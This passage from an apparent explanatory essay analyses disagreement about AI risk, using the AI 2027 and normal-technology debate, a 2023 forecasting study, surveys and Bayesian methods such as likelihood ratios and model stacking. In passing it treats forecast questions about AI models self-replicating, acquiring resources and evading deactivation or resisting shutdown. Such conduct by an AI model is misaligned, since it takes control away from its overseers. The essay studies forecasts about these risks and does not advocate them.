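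The two teams also read benchmark scores differently. In November 2025, both expected AI to soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. The AI 2027 team treats high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, as important evidence that AI is close to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests are poor measures of the work they are meant to represent. The AI 2027 team accepts that there is an important gap between scores and real usefulness, but disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about its size.

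One side therefore thinks a high RE-Bench score is likely even if AI is still far from automating research, while the other thinks it is less likely. The two likelihoods can still be compared. As with the distance to the stars, both depend on an assumption that both sides understand, in this case how well performance on the test carries over to real research.

### What the two teams agreed on

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year. They said that talking live made it easier to understand the other side, and that being able to edit the conversation before publication made participants less afraid of asking stupid questions. They had also joined several efforts to find cruxes and choose indicators that might help decide between the two worldviews.

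The joint statement they were then preparing came out on 12 November in the magazine Asterisk. It grew partly out of a two-day workshop in July, where Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and a member of the AI 2027 team looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

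| Subject | What both teams accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be normal | Whether it is likely |
| Benchmarks | AI will probably master most existing ones soon | How much the scores mean for real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Whether the fix takes five to ten years or much longer |
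| Overall importance | At least as great as the internet's | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
| Alignment | Unsolved, and not safe as the only defence | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| A secret intelligence explosion | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Whether rapid self-improvement is likely |

On policy, they also agreed that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems, that companies should be more transparent and accept independent audits, that governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. The AI Futures Project had already described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

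The statement also supplied some dates that had been missing from each side's case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Three members of the AI 2027 team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Readers can now estimate how likely a world full of strong AGI in 2040 is under each view, which was much harder from the original essays.

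The two teams must have understood each other's claims to write this document. But because they agree about the next few years, events in those years will do little to distinguish their views. Both teams recognised this when they called for new metrics that could tell the two views apart.

Some of the agreement also depends on vague words. The teams wrote that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". A year later, METR judged that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, while people were still doing the most important research. The teams had given no figure for "dramatically", so each can decide afterwards whether a doubling counts.

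Of Kuhn's three claims, the one about standards fits the AI dispute best. Definitions and more detailed descriptions reduced the difficulties with "superintelligence" and "adoption", but no definition will settle how much a scenario or a subjective probability should count as evidence. Even so, different standards have not made either side immune to evidence. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. To use that test, the two sides would only have to agree on which tasks the assistant must do and how often it may fail.

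## What studies of the disputants have found

Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team have explained their disagreement at length, but they are only a few people and may not be typical. The 2023 study covered a larger group, some worried about AI risk and others sceptical of it, and its organisers recorded what each participant thought particular pieces of evidence would mean. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the detailed results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and later presented the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

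### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. All 11 sceptics had taken part in a 2022 forecasting tournament and had put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended or approved them.

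Participants debated on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's odds fell from 333 times the sceptics' to 208 times, so the gap shrank by only about 2 decibans, from 25 to 23.

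Much of this small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One sceptic doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the groups kept disagreeing. At the end, participants wrote the best arguments for each side, and each group's summary of the other's case largely matched that group's own. Some participants still complained that the others had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

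Many of these participants had thought about AI risk before, which makes the result less of a problem for the standard Bayesian account. Someone who has already taken an argument into account should not change their view on hearing it again. The organisers had also chosen the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap does not show how far apart forecasters and AI experts usually are.

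### Likelihood ratios from conditional forecasts

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might serve as cruxes, most with a deadline of 2030, and selected the most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely it was and how probable a catastrophe would be if it happened. Comparing that second estimate with a person's current one reveals a likelihood ratio that they never had to state:

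likelihood ratio = odds of catastrophe if the event happens / current odds of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute uses two hypothetical participants to show how informative people's best questions were. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25% would lower it to 6.2% if a certain event happened, which multiplies the odds by about 0.2. A sceptic at 1% would rise to 3.37%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5. These figures describe different events, one reassuring and the other alarming, so they don't show that the two people disagree about evidence.

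A fair comparison needs both sides' forecasts about the same event. The strongest shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". This is close to the shutdown finding that Anna and Ben considered. Rosenberg and colleagues give full forecasts on this question for four participants from the middle of one of their rankings, using invented names.

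| | Blake (sceptic) | Flint (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Riley (concerned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 1.10% | 22.9% | 30% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if METR makes the finding | 0.22% | 1.30% | 30.5% | 35% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Probability of the finding | 15% | 1% | 31.5% | 55% |
| Probability of the finding if catastrophe is coming | 16.5% | 1.2% | 42% | 64% |
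| Probability of the finding if it is not | 15% | 1.0% | 28% | 51% |

The participants gave the percentages in the first, second and fourth rows, and the rest are calculated with Bayes' rule. For example, Yael's 42% is 30.5% × 31.5% / 22.9%. Because participants revised their views during the study, the starting estimate has to be the one the person gave for that question. The study's data, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, therefore pairs each conditional forecast with its own starting estimate. Yael's was 22.9% here but 17.5% for a question about robots.

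The four likelihood ratios are close together. Yael's odds of catastrophe are 148 times Blake's, a gap of about 22 decibans, but their likelihood ratios for the finding differ by a factor of only 1.3, or about 1 deciban. Almost all of their disagreement therefore predates this evidence, as it would if they differed mainly in their priors. But we cannot tell from these figures whether Yael and Blake began with different priors or interpreted years of earlier evidence through different models.

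Flint and Riley would raise their odds by similar factors, but their likelihoods are far apart. If AI is going to cause a catastrophe by 2100, Riley thinks the finding has a 64% chance and Flint thinks it has a 1.2% chance. They probably have different catastrophes in mind. "By 2100" covers both a disaster in 2035 and one in 2095, and tests in the 2020s are much more likely to give warning of the earlier one. If Riley expects any catastrophe to come early and Flint expects it to come late, they are weighting the models inside a composite hypothesis differently, as Anna and Ben did with early and late bottlenecks.

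The group medians give a different impression, but they can mislead about how individuals would update, because the medians before and after the finding may come from different people. The median sceptic estimate would rise from 0.10% to 1% after the finding, a ratio of 10, while the concerned median would stay at 25%, a ratio of 1. This makes it look as if the sceptics would treat the finding as strong evidence and the concerned group would ignore it. The concerned group's medians could not all be one coherent person's estimates, because their median would fall to 22.78% if METR did not make the finding, and someone whose estimate would fall without the finding would have to raise it with the finding.

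The concerned participants' median also hides a disagreement among them. Some thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would be mildly reassuring because it would show that evaluators could catch such abilities in time. Their ratios for the same event were therefore both above and below 1.

Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to this question to narrow the gap between Blake and Yael by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If METR did not make the finding, the gap would shrink because Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% while Blake's would barely change. If METR did make it, the gap would grow to 30 points.

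The figure is as low as 5% partly because the sceptics started from a low estimate. Under Bayes' rule, someone whose estimate is 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because otherwise their expected future estimate would exceed their present one. Two people with very different priors must therefore expect most single pieces of evidence to leave them far apart, even if they agree on what each piece means.

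### What each group would count as evidence

The two groups would learn most from mostly different events. Concerned participants wanted to know whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried and whether major powers would go to war. Sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, whether a technology capable of killing everyone was likely by 2100, and whether an AI system would swing an election on its own initiative.

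The groups' forecasts about a theoretical solution to alignment show how large this difference can be. The median forecast in both groups was a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the problem would agree that some solution should work. If that happened, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.06. The sceptics' median would stay at 0.10%, a ratio of 1. Although these are again medians, the contrast is large, and we would expect it if the sceptics' model had no causal link from alignment theory to catastrophe. A simpler explanation is that the sceptics may not have trusted the panel, chosen by the concerned group, that would decide whether the solution counted.

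Trust in alignment researchers mattered when participants considered whether at least three of five named researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, Riley would lower his or her own estimate from 30% to 15%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. One sceptic, alias Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues expect this question to push the groups further apart than any other due by 2030. The alignment researchers will probably not halve their estimates, and people like Riley would then become slightly more worried while the sceptics' views stayed the same.

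Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants mostly take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. But participants might also simply follow their peers, and the study could not distinguish between these explanations. Social influence could therefore explain part of the gap. If people in each group learn about AI mainly from others who already agree with them, the groups can continue to disagree even when their members would interpret the same evidence the same way.

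The concerned and sceptical groups also did not each have their own shared model of AI. The organisers asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median probability of such growth was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, but members of each group disagreed with one another about whether it would be good or bad news.

| If the economy grows by more than 15% in a year | Concerned | Sceptics |
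|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe becomes more likely | 5 | 5 |
| No change | 0 | 4 |
| Catastrophe becomes less likely | 6 | 2 |

Some participants argued that such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others argued that it would show how powerful and dangerous AI had become. A person could reasonably give some weight to both arguments. People who weighted them differently would update in opposite directions even if they shared a hypothesis space, as in the networks that Jern and colleagues studied.

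Some of these conditional forecasts were too unstable to reveal anyone's settled model. One question concerned two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. Concerned participants' median probability of catastrophe after such events was 37% when they had about ten minutes to think and 17% when they had about an hour. Compared with their usual 25%, the ratio went from 1.8 to 0.6, so the same event first raised their forecast and then lowered it. Individual answers given with the longer time ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also have pictured different events. If a question asked about an AI system resisting shutdown, a worried person might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless case that only technically met the definition. They would then appear to disagree about a likelihood when they had considered different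 evidence.

### The same harms on different dates

The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The organisers asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a collapse in people's ratings of their own lives.

| When severe harm from AI occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
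| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows do not add up exactly because each median may come from a different person.)

Both groups also thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450 (both medians). The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. In interviews, sceptics said that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind software, and that using powerful AI might cost too much.

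These reasons resemble the long causal chain of the normal technology thesis. The sceptics expected the first part of the chain to be finished this century and the rest to take hundreds of years. Both groups could express this difference as probabilities over the same dates, so their hypothesis spaces overlapped a great deal. Their causal models seem to explain why they assigned such different probabilities.

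However, the agreement over a thousand years is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has shown that people can forecast that far ahead, and participants may have used both 30% and 40% to mean "quite possible, but less likely than not". The wider definition of harm also brought the groups closer. Their median probabilities that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, a narrower question, were 12% and about 0.02%.

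Rosenberg and colleagues attribute some of the remaining difference to worldviews that go beyond AI. Sceptics trusted the world's historical tendency to change slowly and doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. One concerned participant, under the name Teshi, said that sceptics calculate the risk by listing the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplying their probabilities, whereas concerned participants list the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

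Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of going right. If a catastrophe requires all five to go wrong, its probability is about 3%. If preventing one requires all five to go right, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. Two people could agree on the chance of every step and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how the steps combine. Their models differ, but each person can easily explain theirs to the other.

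### Causes, forecasts and definitions

Koçak and colleagues analysed arguments about AI risk made on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Many of the guests worked in science or technology. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, then sorted the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values.

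For existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. The researchers then looked for incompatible premises within each pair and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another disagreement were resolved. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

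To see which kinds of premise are most prone to cause disagreement, Koçak and colleagues compared each kind's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the two arguments.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |
| Definitions | 4% | 5% |

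Causal beliefs and forecasts together account for two thirds of the root disagreements. The excess is 11.5 percentage points for causal disagreements (95% interval 6 to 17) and 15 points for forecasts (95% interval 11 to 19). The 7,526 pairs are far from independent because they come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, but the researchers allowed for this when calculating the intervals.

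This evidence favours the view that the two sides have different causal models over the view that they cannot understand each other's terms. It is weaker evidence on whether they have different models or put different numbers into the same one. "Will capabilities grow gradually enough?" concerns a rate, which two people who agree on every causal link could still estimate differently, whereas "Can well-behaved AI make failures recoverable?" may concern whether a link exists. The forecasts are ambiguous in the same way, because a person's forecast can come from their priors, their causal model or both.

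The small share of definitional disagreements also does not rule out untranslatable differences, which could be missing from the results because of how the researchers defined a disagreement. They counted two premises as a disagreement only if the premises made incompatible claims about the same proposition. If two guests mean different things by "superintelligence", a language model that misses this will match their claims anyway and record a disagreement about forecasts or causes.

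Unstated premises make this harder to check. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest never stated. The language models supplied these premises by assuming that the argument was coherent. Guests left about 40% of definitional premises and 32% of causal ones unstated, compared with 5% of forecasts. If a model fills in a missing definition with the most common one, two guests' vocabularies may look more alike than they are. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had reservations about only four. This is good evidence that the extraction worked, but the models had to make further judgements to compare arguments and identify root disagreements.

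The method can find conceptual disputes in at least some cases. When Koçak and colleagues applied it to AI companions, definitions and values each made up a larger share of the root disagreements than of the premises, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk were usually disputing the same claim, and contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. For companions the figure was only 26%, and the two sides often seemed to be making different claims.

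Selection could still explain part of the pattern. One host chose the guests and asked the questions, and many of the guests were technical, so arguments about how AI works were likely to come up. The guests were also speaking in public, and the reasons they gave may not be the ones that formed their opinions. But Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 study, which used a very different method, also attributed the disagreement mainly to causal models and forecasts rather than morals. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that moral differences are the main source of the disagreement.

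### Unfamiliar terms and clusters of opinion

Most participants in these studies had thought a good deal about AI risk, but many AI experts have not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. Field describes two worldviews among them, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

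People who agreed that future AI systems will be "tools without their own goals or drives" tended to think that we can always turn off a badly behaved system and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Such correlations fit the idea of a worldview, but they don't prove there are two separate groups, because the same pattern would appear if people were spread evenly from unconcerned to very concerned. The statements also support one another, since a tool without goals wouldn't be expected to resist being turned off. People who share a model could therefore disagree on the whole set of statements because they differ in just one prior, about whether AI will have goals.

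The respondents did not divide neatly either. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. That position is coherent, but it fits neither worldview as Field describes them.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some technical terms. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. It is central to many arguments that AI poses an existential risk, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15%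 thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI system, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This would be unawareness, but the link between familiarity and concern is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation even if the reading changed nobody's mind.

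Field's recruitment method could have exaggerated the link. About 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The safety researchers, who know the terms through their work, made up 9% of respondents, or about ten people at most. Most of them came from a fellowship programme that Field had also attended.

An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether arguments change minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A brief excerpt may also be too little to make someone aware of a new hypothesis.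 Even the eight-week study in 2023 is an imperfect test, because the sceptics were chosen for their scepticism and may have been unusually hard to persuade.

### A forecast from 2022 that has come due

Participants in the 2022 tournament from which the sceptics came also forecast nearer events, including when an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Superforecasters expected this in 2035 and the tournament's experts in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and about five years earlier than the experts did. The superforecasters had also given extinction by 2100 a lower probability, with a median of 0.38% compared with 3% among AI experts.

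The Olympiad result weakens one reason for deferring to superforecasters, their reputation for accuracy. They earned it mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, and the result suggests that their accuracy may not carry over to AI. But a single question cannot establish who is better at forecasting AI, and both groups made the same kind of mistake, so the result does not show that the experts are more likely to be right about extinction.

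Both groups also expected progress in mathematics to make little difference to the risk. In 2023, the organisers asked about AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics thought this more likely, with a median of 20% against the concerned group's 10%. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such problems and 23.75% if it did not. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

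The record matters more for the dates. The sceptics relied heavily on the idea that change takes a long time, and the Olympiad result came sooner than they expected. One response is to shift their whole schedule ten years earlier. If their 12% probability of severe harm between 2100 and 2200 is spread evenly, this shift moves about 1.2 percentage points to before 2100 and raises their estimate for this century from 7.6% to 8.8%.

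Another response is to treat the error as an error about the speed of progress. In 2022, the superforecasters thought the gold medal was 13 years away, and it took three, so progress was about four times as fast as they expected. If everything else the sceptics expected also happened four times as fast, the harm they expected by about 2334 would happen by 2100. Their estimate for this century would rise to about 23%, much closer to the concerned group's 35%.

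The right response depends on what sets the pace. If hospitals, laws and factories cause most of the delay, a surprise in mathematics is weak evidence of how long the rest will take, and 8.8% may even be too high. If AI capabilities set the pace, the larger adjustment makes more sense. A sceptic who holds the normal technology view and one who expected AI to improve slowly could have given the same forecast in 2022, but they should now respond to the error differently.

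## How to tell the kinds of disagreement apart, and why it matters for decisions

A probability on its own does not show which model produced it. Four tests can reveal more, though each can also mislead. To see them at work, suppose that two government advisers, Maya and Leo, disagree about whether AI will have reorganised most industries within ten years. Maya gives this a 30% chance and Leo gives it 5%. (All their figures are illustrative.)

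### Compare how both sides move

A survey then reports that the hours people spend using AI at work have doubled in a year. Maya's probability rises to 62% and Leo's to 5.5%. Her odds were about 8 times his before the survey and are about 28 times his afterwards. If they had differed only in their priors for this hypothesis, the ratio would have stayed at about 8. If one had gone up and the other down, that would also have ruled out a difference in priors alone, because people with the same likelihood ratio update in the same direction.

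Economists have applied this idea to analysts who forecast company earnings. In the standard model, an analyst's revised forecast is a weighted average of the old forecast and the figure the latest announcement points to. If one analyst expects earnings of $2 a share, another expects $3, and both think an announcement points to $2.60, the first should move up and the second down. If both think it points to $4, both should move up, though perhaps by different amounts. As long as they read the announcement the same way, the first analyst can't move down while the second moves up.

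Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, tested the standard model, which assumes that everyone interprets public news identically. Revisions to the forecasts of stockbrokers' research analysts seemed inconsistent with that assumption, and the relation between trading and share prices around announcements did not fit it either. An interest rate cut, for example, makes some traders expect higher share prices and others suspect that the economy is weakening. The two groups may then trade heavily with each other while the price hardly changes. Bamber, Barron and Stober, in *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, later found evidence that trading of this kind reflects different interpretations.

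Differences in priors could still explain part of these results. *Differential Interpretation of Public Information* therefore introduced a measure that excludes these differences, and again found that analysts interpreted the same news in significantly different ways.

Analysts are easier to study than people who argue about AI, because they revise their forecasts often and companies soon publish the actual earnings. When there are only one or two revisions to compare, small inaccuracies in the reported probabilities matter. Someone who reports 1% might mean 0.6% or 1.4%, and the odds for those two figures differ by more than a factor of 2. Maya may also have learned something else that same week that Leo did not.

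Patton and Timmermann (2010) found a way to separate differences in information from differences in models. They compared how widely forecasters disagreed about economic growth and inflation in a given year as that year approached. Private information about the current economy helps little in forecasting a distant year, so wide disagreement at long range is more likely to come from differences in models. Researchers could do the same for AI by asking people repeatedly about the same future year.

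### Ask about each specific model

The changed ratio shows that Maya and Leo interpreted the survey differently, but not why. They now write down two ways in which industries might fail to reorganise. In the fad model, people soon stop finding new uses for AI. In the shallow model, they use it more and more, but their organisations keep working much as before. Each adviser then says how likely the survey result was under every model, including the one the other adviser finds most plausible.

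| | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the result if industries reorganise | 60% | 60% |
| Likelihood under the fad model | 5% | 5% |
| Likelihood under the shallow model | 60% | 60% |
| Weight on the fad model, if industries do not reorganise | 80% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of reorganisation | 3.75 | 1.1 |

They agree on every likelihood, so their different weights explain the whole change in the ratio between their odds, as with Anna and Ben. They need evidence on whether firms that use AI heavily also change how they work. Further argument about the survey would waste their time.

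If the two people had disagreed about a likelihood, the next step would have been to ask each for the causal reasoning behind their figure. They might find that one sees a causal link the other denies, or that the model needs dividing further. For example, they might disagree about the shallow model until they split it into one version where managers resist change and another where regulators forbid it. A disagreement about likelihoods is therefore weak evidence of rival causal structures until they have tried to divide the models more finely.

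Agreement can be misleading too. People find it hard to reason inside a model they reject. Leo might agree to suppose that industries reorganise but still picture the cautious regulators he expects, and so give a figure from his own model. He might also accept Maya's figure because he has no view of his own. Asking for reasons helps expose both problems. It is better to ask before the evidence arrives, because afterwards people are tempted to say their favourite model predicted it.

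### Ask what would change each person's mind

Maya asks Leo what would bring him to even odds. He says he would get there if a quarter of large firms rebuilt at least one whole department around AI within three years. He gives that rebuilding a 4% chance, and Maya gives it 40%.

Leo's answer shows that his prior for reorganisation is not effectively zero, because he can name an observation that would take him from 5.5% to 50%. He might still not bother to look for it, because by his own estimate of how likely it is, finding out whether it occurs would move him by an average of only 3.6 percentage points. If Maya's estimate is right, the average is 19 points. The Forecasting Research Institute has been exploring a measure of this kind, called "counterpart credences", of how much one side should expect to change its mind if the other side is right about how likely an event is. It also suggests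 looking for "red and green flags", events that would greatly change one side's view even if they are very unlikely.

Maya then asks about one route to reorganisation, in which AI systems redesign whole industries without waiting for managers or regulators. Leo gives this a probability of one in 100,000. The strongest evidence he can imagine in the next five years has a likelihood ratio of 20, which would raise his probability to only 0.02%. His nonzero prior will therefore act like zero in any decision due within those five years. If he could not name any evidence that would raise it, Maya would need to find out whether he considered the route impossible or did not understand what she meant.

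Someone may also refuse to change their view because they lack a causal link, as Clara does, so Maya should ask about several kinds of evidence before she calls Leo dogmatic. People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. In the 2023 study, participants' answers about the same event changed with the time they had to think. The best check is to write the answers down and compare them with what people do when the event happens.

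### Check each model against the data

So far, Maya and Leo have compared three models with one another, but all three could be wrong. Suppose that the survey also breaks its figures down by industry, and that AI use quadrupled in some industries while barely growing in others. All three models treat industries as much alike. Maya and Leo fit each model to the data and use it to generate 1,000 artificial surveys. With every model, the real differences between industries are larger than those in at least 997 of the artificial surveys.

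Updating on this pattern by Bayes' rule barely changes the odds among the three models, because all three made it about equally improbable. But the models clearly lack something, perhaps the legal liability that firms in some industries face when AI makes a mistake. Maya and Leo should add the missing factor before they argue further, because without it they could mistake fast change in a few industries for the beginning of a general change.

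Statisticians call this procedure a posterior predictive check. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that such checks are essential to good Bayesian work, although they fall outside Bayes' rule. A Bayesian calculation treats one of the listed models as exactly true, but the scientist running it usually knows that none of them is. Someone therefore has to check separately whether the models could have produced the data.

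Their main example comes from Gelman's research on American elections. The first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but gave income the same effect on votes in every state. When the researchers plotted the model's predictions against survey responses, the two did not match. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

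A check can also show that a model needs to change before anyone has a better one. At the start of the 20th century, physicists knew from the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, although they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

Passing a check is good evidence for a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong. Gelman and Shalizi take this standard, which they call severity, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. By this standard, another high benchmark score is a weak check of either worldview, because AI 2027 expects AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The most useful are those that would fail soon if the thesis were wrong.

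Gelman and Shalizi point out that with enough data, any statistical model will fail some check, so the aim is to find errors that would undermine a particular conclusion. Someone who runs a hundred checks will also see a few failures by chance. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), statisticians disagree about whether these checks are sensitive enough, and Gelman acknowledges that the philosophy behind them is underdeveloped. No check can test what a model implies about a situation that has not occurred yet, such as AI research accelerating itself.

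### When people with the same prior should act differently

Suppose that a government should adopt costly precautions, such as the power to inspect AI companies and halt the training of a dangerous system, if the probability of an intelligence explosion is above 5%. Anna and Ben both start at 3%. The pace of AI progress then doubles, and they update on this evidence using the likelihood ratios of 1.4 for Anna and 5.2 for Ben that came from their different views of when research would hit a bottleneck.

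| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an explosion before the news | 3% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Probability of an explosion after the news | 4% | 14% |
| Precautions worth their cost? | No | Yes |

Anna and Ben would give a government opposite advice, although they started with the same probability of an explosion and saw the same evidence.

Varying the prior to see whether the answer changes, as analysts often do to test a recommendation, would be misleading here. An analyst who used Anna's ratio and tried every prior from 2% to 3.5% would get results from 2.8% to 4.8%, and would report that the case against precautions was robust. With Ben's ratio, any prior above 1% justifies them. The analyst should also have varied the weights on early and late bottlenecks, which are not visible in a single prior for "an explosion."

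The source of the disagreement also determines which research is worth funding. If Anna and Ben had differed in their priors for an explosion, studies of how often past technologies had brought sudden change might have helped. Since they differ over bottlenecks, it would be better to measure how much a shortage of computing power slows AI research.

Some disagreements don't affect the decision. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. If two people's estimates are both above the threshold for a policy, or both below it, they can agree on what to do without settling who is right.

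### Averaging the models

A government has to set AI policy before its advisers agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI's trajectory and says policymakers must act under uncertainty. One way to do so is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's forecasts by the probability that the model is true.

To choose a policy this way, an analyst should average each policy's consequences across the models. Averaging the models' dates instead can give a useless result. If AI transforms society in 5 years under one model and in 55 under another, the average is 30 years, and a plan designed for that date might suit neither case.

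Model averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call the method flawed when this assumption fails, and recommend stacking instead. Stacking selects the mixture of models that predicts best, whether or not any of them is true. It scores a model's prediction of each outcome after fitting the model to all the other outcomes, so that no prediction is tested on data used to make it.

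The coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how model averaging differs from stacking. Suppose we have only two models of it, one with a heads rate of 50% and one with a rate of 70%, and we start with equal weights. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, model averaging puts 92% of the weight on the 50% model, which fits the tosses slightly better, and gives the next toss a 52% chance of heads. With more tosses, the averaged forecast will settle at 50%. Stacking gives each model half the weight and forecasts 60%, which is correct even though neither model is.

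Stacking can't always correct for a bad list of models. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, no mixture of the two models could produce the right forecast. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) points out, as Yao and colleagues had, that a weighted mixture cannot reproduce every true distribution. The two reasoners who each ignored the other's variable had the same problem, because the best probability lay outside the range of their forecasts.

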